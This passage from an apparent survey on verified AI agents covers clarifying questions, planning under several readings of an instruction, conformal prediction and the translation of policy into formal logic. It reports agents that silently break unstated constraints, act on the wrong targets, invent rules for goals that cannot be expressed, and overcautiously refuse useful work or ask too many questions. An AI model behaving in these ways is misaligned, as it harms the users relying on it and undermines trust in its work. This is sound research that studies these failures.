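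Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let agents ask questions. Their 205 scenarios contain requirements that agents can discover by looking around, and the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. They discarded every scenario that all the frontier models they tried could pass, so the figure describes hard cases. Their examples are still fair tests of implicature. In one, two colleagues want to share a pair of earphones, and the agent should switch the sound to mono so that each hears everything.

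### Gaps that prompt no question

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what damage each kind of gap does. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Five models, each in four different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), produced 20,160 runs. The agents could ask questions but got no replies, and the researchers used the complete version to estimate how much answers would have helped.

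When the instructions omitted the goal, agents finished only 13.8% of tasks but rarely broke a rule. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke an unstated constraint. Answering the questions that agents asked would have raised success by an estimated 24.1 points for missing goals, but only 3.2 points for missing constraints. Some of the rules were local ones that no newcomer could infer, so it would be harsh to blame the agents for every breach, but they gave little sign that anything was missing.

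Ji and colleagues tested agents on 2,208 prompts covering 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems. The prompts varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the prompt named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were, and in 75.1% the agent touched something it shouldn't have. Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but they acted almost as often on shared production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact. They tested fairly small models, one of which asked in only 1.7% of runs.

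Current models also often ask about things the user has already said. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of runs on information tasks. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 24% concerned something the user had left out.

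Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured whether a question is worth asking. Their 43 tasks involve planning, such as delivery routes and staff rotas, with several facts that only a simulated operator knows. They score a plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (unworkable), and define the value of an unknown fact as

Δ = min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true).

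Δ is the worst result the safest plan can have while the agent doesn't know the fact. For example, the agent may not know whether Hartley's deadline was extended. If the roofers finished on 20 April, paying is right with or without an extension, so Δ is 0 and asking would waste the manager's time. If the roofers finished on 4 May, either choice could be wrong, so Δ is high.

Many of the facts that matter in these tasks are paired with one that sounds just as important but makes no difference. Before submitting a plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that matter and 32–41% of their irrelevant counterparts. On the larger tasks, even this small preference disappeared. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly eight questions per task, and its first plan was still unworkable 58% of the time. The rules made asking harder than it is in most offices,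 because the operator would not answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?"

Earlier benchmarks may have been too easy in another respect. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. They tended to say only that the plan was wrong. Tests with simulated users may therefore overestimate how well agents would recover with real managers.

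A verified agent can catch some of these gaps mechanically. If a payment needs an account, and the agent may use only an account that appears in the instruction or the company's records, an empty account field blocks the payment until somebody fills it. This check catches missing context, which agents already tend to ask about, but not a missing constraint, which leaves no field empty. If the designers never gave the world model a variable for gutters, the record of the Hartley job will look complete even though the gutters are still on the lorry.

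## Verifying a plan when an instruction has several readings

An agent that can't tell which meaning an instruction has can sometimes avoid choosing by finding a plan that is acceptable under every plausible meaning. Engineers already treat physical uncertainty this way, and proponents of guaranteed safe AI can extend the method to language.

### Models that are vague but never wrong

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If B is the set of things that can really happen and M is the set the model allows, then B ⊆ M, so a proof that covers everything in M also covers everything in B. For example, a proof that a device works at any temperature below 50 degrees applies in a room at 20 degrees. The drawback is that the verifier will reject a device that fails at 45 degrees even if the room never gets that hot.

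Dalrymple and colleagues propose this treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. The world model can list ways each person might behave without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification for all of them. Because a single adequate specification is hard to write, they also allow a system to have a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. Some planners already handle both known probabilities and sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot whose goals are written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and timing.

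For an instruction, let R be the set of plausible readings, where a reading is one candidate formal meaning. The verifier accepts a plan only if

the plan satisfies r for every reading r in R.

If R contains the reading the author intended, an accepted plan satisfies that reading, even though nobody has identified it. A verifier needs no new machinery to check this, because it can join the formulas with "and" and check them as one formula.

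Checking a plan against every reading works better for prohibitions than for goals. If an instruction might forbid payments over £5,000 or over £10,000, an agent that obeys both limits is merely cautious. But an agent told to "clear the Hartley account" could satisfy both readings by settling the account and then deleting it. To block that plan, the "settle" reading must also include the condition that the account stays in the records.

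### Three readings of "on time"

In the earlier case, the company extended Hartley's deadline from 30 April to 7 May and the roofers finished on 4 May. Suppose also that the invoice is due on 3 June, today is 20 May, and the company had booked solar fitters to start on the roof on 6 May. The agent gives each reading a weight, meaning its estimate of the probability that the manager intended that reading.

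| Reading of "on time" | Weight | Latest acceptable finish | Pay today | Hold for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the extended deadline | 0.7 | 7 May | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Before the solar fitters came | 0.2 | 5 May | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| By the original deadline | 0.1 | 30 April | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

Paying today is acceptable under two of the three readings, with a combined weight of 0.9, so a verifier that requires a plan to be acceptable under all three will reject it. Holding the payment passes because no reading requires the company to pay before 3 June.

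Holding the payment stops being acceptable on 3 June. On that date the two lenient readings require payment and the strict one forbids it, so no plan satisfies all three.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, describe four less demanding criteria for planning with a weighted set of formulas. A plan scores +1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for one it breaks, and the criteria differ in which formulas they count and whether they use the weights. Applied to the invoice, they give these results:

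| Criterion | What it maximises | Before 3 June | On 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Score on the single likeliest formula | Tie | Pay |
| Maximum coverage | Unweighted score on all formulas | Hold | Pay |
| Minimum regret | Weighted score on all formulas | Hold | Pay |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | Weighted score on the likeliest formulas, up to 90% | Tie | Pay |
| Every reading in R | No score: the plan must satisfy all | Hold | Neither |

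Shah and colleagues regard minimum regret as the natural choice when a system has inferred the formulas from demonstrations, as their table-setting robot did. Under all four of their criteria, the agent would pay on the due date. That may be a sensible bet for a single invoice, but if the weights are right, an agent that makes it on a hundred invoices will go against what the manager meant about ten times.

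### When a question is worth its cost

The agent can also ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the decision as a case of the value of information, an idea it traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966:

value of asking = expected loss of the best plan without the answer − expected loss with the answer.

If this value exceeds the cost of asking, the agent should ask the manager. Suppose the company would lose a £2,000 deduction by paying for late work, and Hartley offers a £50 discount for payment by 22 May. Paying today has an expected loss of 0.1 × £2,000, or £200. Holding the payment until the discount lapses has an expected loss of 0.9 × £50, or £45. If the manager's answer removes both losses, it is worth £45. The agent should therefore ask if the question would take £5 of the manager's time, but hold the payment if reaching the manager would cost £100.

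The decision to ask depends more on timing than on the exact weights. If asking costs £5, it remains the best choice as long as the original deadline has a weight between 0.25% and 90%. But once the discount has lapsed, an answer has no value until 3 June, when the agent needs one.

This cost rule can conflict with the requirement that a plan satisfy every reading. If a wrong payment cost only £30, paying at once would have an expected loss of £3, which is less than the cost of asking. The cost rule would then favour paying, but the verifier would still reject that plan. Designers who want a guarantee can have the verifier remove every plan that fails under at least one reading, then use costs to choose between holding and asking.

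In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents such a rule for 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points when questions were heavily penalized. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the option of acting and then accepting a correction from the user. This works well for a draft payment, which the manager can reject, but badly for a bank transfer that has already gone through.

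*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the exchange shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. The paper also aims for questions that improve what the agent does next. This second aim matters for the invoice, because asking whether the manager meant 7 May or 5 May could settle most of the uncertainty without changing the payment. A question about whether the original deadline still counts concerns only a tenth of the weight, but the answer determines whether Hartley gets paid.

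### Inferring goals from words and actions

The words of an instruction are only part of the evidence the agent can use to set its weights. Suppose the agent sees that the manager has started drafting a letter claiming a deduction from Hartley for lateness. Assume that a manager who meant the original deadline would do this 50% of the time, and a manager who meant either of the others would do it 2% of the time. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight of the original deadline rises from 0.1 to about 0.74, so the least likely reading becomes the most likely.

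Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that makes such inferences. It models a person who has a goal, works out a joint plan for both parties, starts on their own part, and puts a few of the planned actions into an instruction. The assistant then reasons backwards:

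P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

A conventional planner assigns higher probability to actions that lead efficiently to the goal. A language model supplies the probability of the words, given the planned actions that the person might be describing. CLIPS doesn't count its own actions as evidence, because it might otherwise infer from having stood still so far that the person's goal required no help. Finally, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers possible.

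The tests consisted of 30 puzzles, in which a person wants one of four gems that are often behind locked doors, and 25 household problems. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out to bring three of each. On the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only words and 0.31 when it used only actions. People who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. On the household problems, the three versions averaged 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25.

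In another puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be opened when there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, which helps whichever gem the person wants. This resembles a plan that is acceptable under every reading, but CLIPS found it by averaging costs, which can also favour a plan that fails badly under an unlikely goal.

CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which is feasible with four gems or a dozen household tasks but not with everything a manager might want. It also can't ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ways to overcome both limits, such as sampling the most likely goals. But a goal missing from the list of possible goals has probability zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

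### Choosing how many readings to keep

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for keeping enough candidates that the right one is among them with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that receive instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Their method has five steps:

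1. Collect N example instructions and record what each author meant. They used 400.
2. For each example, have a language model propose four actions, add "an option not listed here", and give each of the five options a probability.
3. Score the example as 1 minus the probability of the right option, so that a high score means the model did badly.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate that the user will accept. Call this score q.
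5. For a new instruction, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the N + 1 scores. It therefore exceeds q with probability at most ε, and the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if more than one does.

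Suppose the company has 99 past instructions with known meanings and accepts a failure rate ε of 5%. If the 95th score is 0.92, the agent keeps every reading with a weight of at least 0.08. All three readings of "on time" meet that threshold, so the verifier blocks the payment. If the company instead accepts 15% and the 85th score is 0.85, the agent drops the original deadline because its weight is below 0.15. Both remaining readings allow payment, so the verifier approves it. Whether the agent pays Hartley today therefore depends on the company's choice of ε.

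Unlike the criteria that use weights directly, this guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, so the robot asks more questions. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the planner chose correctly 87% of the time with either PaLM-2L or GPT-3.5, both now old. But GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, and the robot needed help in 86% of cases with it, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L. *Introspective Planning* (2024) tries to make the sets more precise by having the model explain the possible actions before it predicts which is right.

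*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal sets while building a temporal-logic formula one symbol at a time. If several symbols remain possible, a second language model narrows the set, and if that isn't enough, the user decides. With a target of 99%, the system got 99.24% of formulas right and needed a person's help with 4% of them. Without the second model, it needed help with 36.5%. The instructions were for robot tasks, such as "Never pick up crate 8", and were simpler than most office email.

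One errand contains a "while" that allows two formulas with different meanings. Sundarsingh and colleagues marked the one they intended as correct and warn that a user who reads such sentences differently could undermine the guarantee. So if one manager labels the company's examples and another writes the instructions, R may reliably contain what the first manager would have meant by them.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, argue that conformal sets don't suit planners, which need one formula to carry out. Their system either accepts a single translation or returns none. It limits the share of all instructions for which it accepts a wrong formula, using a score based partly on agreement between repeated translations. When they set the limit at 10% and tested on instructions of a different difficulty from the calibration examples, that share rose as high as 15.1%. A filter for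 unfamiliar instructions helped in most such tests, but not in the one that reached 15.1%, because its instructions looked much like the calibration examples.

Their objection to sets is weaker for a verifier, which can check a finished plan against several formulas as easily as against one. The objection still applies when the readings conflict, as they do on 3 June, because no plan can satisfy them all.

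### Missing readings and wide sets

A proof under every reading in R doesn't cover a reading that R leaves out. The option "not listed here" partly solves this problem. The verifier can't check a plan against that option, because it has no formula, but the robot will ask if the language model gives the option enough probability to include it in the set. Generating more readings doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues found cases in which a model never chose the right option in 20 attempts with different prompts.

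All the readings can also omit the same implied requirement, such as paying only once. If the roofers had finished on 28 April, a plan that paid Hartley twice would have passed under all three readings of "on time".

An underspecified instruction may have no intended reading for R to include. If the manager never thought about the missing gutters, R can contain only the decisions the manager might make. A plan acceptable under all of them is still useful because it keeps the choice open. But the company can't label such an instruction for calibration until somebody has decided what to do about the gutters.

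Even when the assumptions of conformal prediction hold, ε replaces the misreading rate in the total risk, and an ε of 5% is far larger than a proved bound of one in a million. Reducing ε to one in a million takes about a million labelled examples, because position (N + 1)(1 − ε) must not exceed N. With fewer examples, the method has to keep every option. Ren and colleagues report that labelling a set of simple examples took about an hour and a half. If each set contained 400, labelling a million would take 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A large company might manage this, but the people who write its instructions, and the way they write them, would have to stay much the same throughout.

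Agents that keep large sets of possible readings often refuse useful work or ask too many questions. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of only 75%, Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help in 92% of trials. Wang and colleagues limited wrong accepted translations to 10% of all instructions, including those the system declines. Under that limit, they could accept only 34.7% of GPT-5.2's translations into one temporal logic and none into another, and up to 29% of the accepted translations could still be wrong. Better translators would help, but the test set contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, and no method can reliably choose between them from the words alone.

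The number of readings also grows quickly with length. An instruction with four ambiguous phrases, each with three readings, has 81 combinations. A plan may satisfy most of them, but failing even one blocks it. A company can permanently reduce the number by defining recurring phrases. If the manager says once that "on time" always refers to the deadline currently in force, the agent can store that definition and apply it to every later invoice.

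## Translating language into formal statements

Before a verifier can check a plan against three readings of "on time", someone has to write each reading as a formula. Computational linguists use the term "semantic parsing" for translating ordinary sentences into formal representations. SHRDLU used hand-written rules for this, and most systems now use a language model. The task is often called autoformalization when the target language has an exact semantics and tools for proving statements.

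*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) reviewed 81 papers on such translation and proposed a common definition. Under that definition, a formalization must be well formed in the formal language and have the same meaning as the original text under some criterion. No program can apply that criterion directly, so researchers use a computable stand-in, such as agreement with an expert's formula, and published accuracy figures measure performance on that stand-in.

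### One sentence of policy in two formal languages

Suppose the company's policy contains the sentence "Do not pay an invoice until the supplier has finished the work on time." Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps, with operators such as G (at every step from now on), F (now or at some later step) and W (weak until). A translator could write:

¬pay W done

The formula requires *pay* to stay false up to the first step at which *done* is true, or forever if that step never comes. The translator has made at least five choices:

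1. "An invoice" means any invoice, so each one needs its own copy of the formula.
2. *pay* is true at the step when the agent orders the transfer, not when the money reaches Hartley's bank.
3. *done* stands for the whole phrase "the supplier has finished the work on time", and once true it stays true. The formula therefore contains no dates, and whatever sets *done* has to compare them.
4. "Until" is weak. The strong version, ¬pay U done, also requires the roofers to finish on time eventually, which the agent can't bring about.
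5. The formula only forbids early payment. An English reader also expects the company to pay once the work is done, which takes a second formula.

The obvious second formula, G(done → F pay), requires another payment after every payment because *done* stays true. The formula F done → F pay avoids this, but it would still let the agent wait ten years to pay.

SMT-LIB is a standard input language for solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a set of formulas true. It handles dates and amounts well. The simplest translation describes a single moment, so "until" becomes a condition that must hold when the agent pays:

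```
(declare-const pay Bool)
(declare-const finished Bool)
(declare-const completion_day Int)
(declare-const deadline_day Int)
(assert (=> pay (and finished
                     (<= completion_day deadline_day))))
```

This version requires further choices. Days are whole numbers counted from the start of 2026, so 30 April is 120 and 4 May is 124. With `<=`, work finished at any hour on the deadline day counts as on time. The variable `finished` is needed because SMT-LIB gives every constant a value, including the completion day of a half-built roof. Without `finished`, if nobody had set that day, the solver could pick one that permits the payment.

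To check a payment, the verifier adds the recorded values to the formal statements and checks whether they can all be true together. With a completion day of 124, the solver returns "unsat" and the verifier blocks the payment. If the agent has misread the notice as 5 April, which is day 95, the solver returns "sat" and the payment goes through.

### Restricting the language

Some of these choices disappear if the author writes in a controlled natural language, a subset of English with a fixed grammar and one official interpretation for each sentence. Researchers at the University of Zurich have developed a well-known one, Attempto Controlled English, since the 1990s. Software translates it into logic by fixed rules. A relative clause always attaches to the nearest noun, so in "the roofers and the painters who have sent a notice", only the painters need to have sent a notice. Quantifiers take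 scope in the order they appear, so a sentence that mentions "every order" before "a manager" allows a different manager for each order. An author who means something else has to reword the sentence.

Logical English, which Robert Kowalski and colleagues designed, does the same for logic programs, which consist of if–then rules. An author declares sentence patterns and builds rules out of them, roughly like this:

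*an invoice is payable if the invoice is for a job and the job finished on a date and the date is on or before the deadline of the job.*

Much earlier, Marek Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues had shown that real legislation can take this form. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), they translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules by hand. One rule says that a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. Statutes suit this treatment because their drafters already write in conditions and exceptions. The Act also presumes that an abandoned newborn found in the country qualifies unless someone shows the contrary. Logic programs can express such a presumption because, unlike classical logic, they can withdraw a conclusion when given a new fact. The program did not define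 vague phrases such as "good character" and left those judgements to a person.

Restricting the input in this way removes much of the problem, because grammar and scope are no longer ambiguous. But no grammar rule determines whether "the deadline of the job" is the original date or the extended one. Writers can also produce a sentence whose official meaning differs from what they intended, because the restricted language still looks like ordinary English. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) also points out that methods based on fixed templates can't express requirements outside those templates, such as deeply nested conditions about time.

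A controlled language is a good choice for the company's own payment policy, because the company can ask the employee who writes it to learn the language. But Hartley's clerk will not learn a controlled language just to write a completion notice.

### Free English in, fixed rules out

Quansah and Bonnah's system accepts unrestricted English and limits guesswork to one stage. A three-billion-parameter language model reads a requirement and a definition of each proposition, then rewrites the requirement in an intermediate language with English keywords, such as "always, if q, then eventually, s". A parser converts the result into LTL by fixed rules. The researchers translated 15 million formulas into the intermediate language and back, and every result was equivalent to the original. Any misunderstanding must therefore arise in the language model's stage, where a person can look for it without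 reading LTL. Another program then rejects formulas that are contradictory or always true, and a repair step tries to fix them.

With the intermediate language, the system's formula was equivalent to the reference for 27.8% of requirements, compared with 16.7% when the model wrote LTL directly. But a fixed mapping carries any misplaced bracket over into the formula. The mapping as printed in the paper has no brackets, so "not p and q" could mean either ¬(p ∧ q) or (¬p) ∧ q, though the working system presumably has them, since its repair step balances parentheses. When Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed every automatic check, 41 had an operator with the wrong scope and 28 confused similar operators, such as weak and strong "until".

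### Four levels of success

A translation can reach four levels: it parses, type-checks, is satisfiable, and is faithful. Each row of the table gives a condition for payment that reaches one level but fails at the next.

| Level reached | Condition for payment | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | `(<= completion_day payee)` | It compares a date with a name |
| Type-checks | `(and (<= completion_day deadline_day) (> completion_day deadline_day))` | No invoice can meet it |
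| Satisfiable | `(>= completion_day deadline_day)` | It accepts late work and rejects early work |
| Faithful | `(<= completion_day deadline_day)` | Nothing, if both variables are the right ones |

Software can check the first three levels from the formula alone, but the designers have to test the condition in a rule by itself, not just the complete rule. The complete rule "if the agent pays, the condition holds" is satisfiable even when the condition is contradictory, because an agent that never pays satisfies it.

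Unfaithful formulas also differ in the harm they do. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, call a formula permissive if it allows everything it should and some things it shouldn't, and strict if it wrongly excludes some acceptable cases. A permissive payment rule pays some late suppliers, while a strict one blocks payment to some punctual ones. A formula can also make both errors, as the reversed inequality in the table does.

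On held-out requirements from thirteen fields, 93.7% of NeuroNL2LTL's outputs parsed, and 86.2% were also satisfiable and not trivially true. Only 27.8% matched the reference, so about 58% of all outputs passed every check but did not match it (the paper's error breakdown implies about 52%). Some of these may be defensible readings of a loosely worded requirement. The general-purpose models compared, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored at most 15.4%, but they date from 2024.

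### When the compiler is satisfied

Mathematics is a cleaner test, because textbook statements are much more precise than office policies. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had various systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A Lean statement that compiles has reached the second level. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching and testing code, produced translations that compiled for 198 statements. Two language models acting as judges accepted 131 of these as faithful.

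Three people then reviewed each of the 67 rejected translations, and the majority found that 13 were faithful. The other 54 were real errors. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's version looks right and compiles, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity.

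Compiler feedback improved the agent's ability to produce valid Lean much more than its ability to produce Lean with the right meaning. With no tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 statements, of which the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback alone, it compiled 203, of which the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76. A designer who lets an agent revise a payment rule until it passes the verifier should expect a similar result, because the error messages concern validity and the model can often resolve them by changing what the rule means.

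Newer models have narrowed this gap considerably. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra compiled 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. A closer review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. The true error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, and the review misses about one error in six. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

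### Where the 24.8% comes from

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck for verified agents. Its main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct. A PDDL planning task consists of a domain file, which defines predicates and actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

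The two numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a task's domain file and an English description of the task, and asked for the problem file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To score an answer, a program turns the generated file and the reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the other facts imply, and tests whether the graphs match, ignoring differences in object names. Of the files GPT-4o produced without examples, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a solution and 24.8% were correct. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, after fine-tuning.

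The range therefore describes two models from 2024, and it partly reflects a formatting error. Two of the three domains don't use object types, but the models kept declaring them, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. Output with a needless type declaration doesn't conform to the domain file, but the model may still have interpreted the English correctly.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. Without examples, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right on the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%, and the smaller, older GPT-4.1-mini got 18.3%. Opus 4.7 got every problem right after up to two rounds of repair. The survey's figure is out of date for tasks like these. However, a perfect score on 60 problems shows only that the error rate is below about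 5%, with 95% confidence.

Rosa and colleagues got a less clear result on problems with durations and quantities, which are closer to a payment policy. Of GPT-5.5's final files, 98.3% passed all the automatic checks, but only 6.7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. The matching test is strict here, and a file that fails it may still be faithful, so the true rate of faithful translation could lie anywhere in a wide range.

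| Translator | Language | Parses or compiles | Satisfiable or solvable | Faithful, by the study's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zuo and colleagues) | PDDL | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| NeuroNL2LTL (Quansah and Bonnah) | LTL | 93.7% | 86.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent (Zhang and colleagues) | Lean | 87.2% | Not tested | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | Lean | 96.0% | Not tested | 83.3% |
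| GPT-5.5, after repair (Rosa and colleagues) | PDDL | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |

Much of the English in these benchmarks is also unusually tidy, listing the facts in nearly the form the translator has to produce. Planetarium generates its descriptions from templates, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) produces its English directly from the PDDL file, with no free paraphrase.

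*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on messier input. Employees of a company that tests video games wrote 90 goals in plain language, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, so the correct response was to decline and explain why. Each model instead wrote formulas for two to four of these 45 goals. This mistake is especially serious for a verified agent, because the verifier would then enforce a rule that nobody asked for.

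### Who chooses the variables

Balyo and colleagues gave each model the domain file and a list of every object. Most of the other studies supply something similar. Bortolotti and colleagues do so explicitly, to test the formalization of constraints separately from the identification of symbols, and each of their prompts contains the complete set of main variables with their names and meanings. Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrans*, also supply the symbols for each item. Their headline accuracy of 94.46% is an even weaker measure of faithfulness, since it measures only whether the formula and the reference are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, which can be true of two unrelated rules.

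These studies measure logical translation, meaning whether a model puts "if", "not" and "until" in the right places. They leave out most of the work of deciding which variable a phrase refers to. NeuroNL2LTL's score fell from 27.8% to 19.3% without the definitions. Even with them, about a quarter of the wrong formulas that Quansah and Bonnah examined had a wrong, missing or invented proposition, or tied one to the wrong thing. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a harder benchmark that withholds the predicates, so the model has to work out which properties of the world the task involves.

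Bortolotti and colleagues' own illustration shows how much can depend on what a variable means. They define *green*, *clear* and *forward* as "the light is green", "the road is clear" and "the car moves forward". They then translate the rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear as

(green ∧ clear) → forward.

With those definitions, the formula requires the car to move forward whenever the light is green and the road is clear, and it also allows the car to run a red light. If *forward* meant "the car may move forward", the same formula would be a reasonable translation of the permission.

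Supplying a list is fair in that a verified agent's world model has a fixed set of variables that a translator can read, but a real list is long and contains near-duplicates. The company's model might record three possible completion dates (the roofers' last day on site, the day the inspector signed and the date on the notice) and two deadlines (the original and an extended one). "Finished on time" then has six possible translations of the form `(<= x y)`. All six parse, type-check and are satisfiable, so the solver's checks don't distinguish them. A benchmark that supplies only one completion day and one deadline leaves the translator just one of the six.

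## Checking that a formal statement means what the text meant

A solver accepts all six translations of "finished on time", so a separate check has to find the right one. Specifications written by recent models still need this check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) evaluated GPT-5.5 and two other models in tests with faulty programs, and found that only a third to a half of their syntactically correct specifications were right.

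No program can directly compare an English sentence with a formula, so designers look for an easier comparison. They can turn the formula back into English and compare the two English texts, translate the sentence several times and compare the formulas, or ask people what should happen in particular cases.

### Turning the formula back into English

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a tool that looks for such mismatches.

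The obvious method is to show a language model both the requirement and the formal statement and ask whether they agree. But a model that has just read "sort a list" expects to find sorting and is inclined to agree. The tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two models:

1. A describing model reads the formal statement, without the requirement, and explains in plain English what it guarantees.
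2. A judge reads the requirement and the description, without the formal statement, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. If they don't, it names the difference.

In one run, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal statement specified removing the last. The describing model wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge spotted the mistake.

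Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, with the formal statements written in the proof languages Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Researchers usually build such benchmarks by introducing errors into correct pairs, so a judge can score well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues rewrote the formal statement in about a third of the pairs without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, and proved that the rewrites preserve meaning.

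Each method's score is its macro recall, which averages the share of faithful statements it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. A method that accepts every statement scores 50%.

| Language | One model sees both texts | Same, with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

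The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Claimcheck's judge also receives these hints, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the remaining gain is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of that gain comes from accepting more faithful statements, which saves reviewers' time but doesn't prevent bad payments. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the single model with hints caught 95.9%. A company that would rather delay a payment than enforce a wrong rule might prefer the single model for Lean. But hiding the requirement from the describing model does help catch errors. When Amster and colleagues let that model see the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

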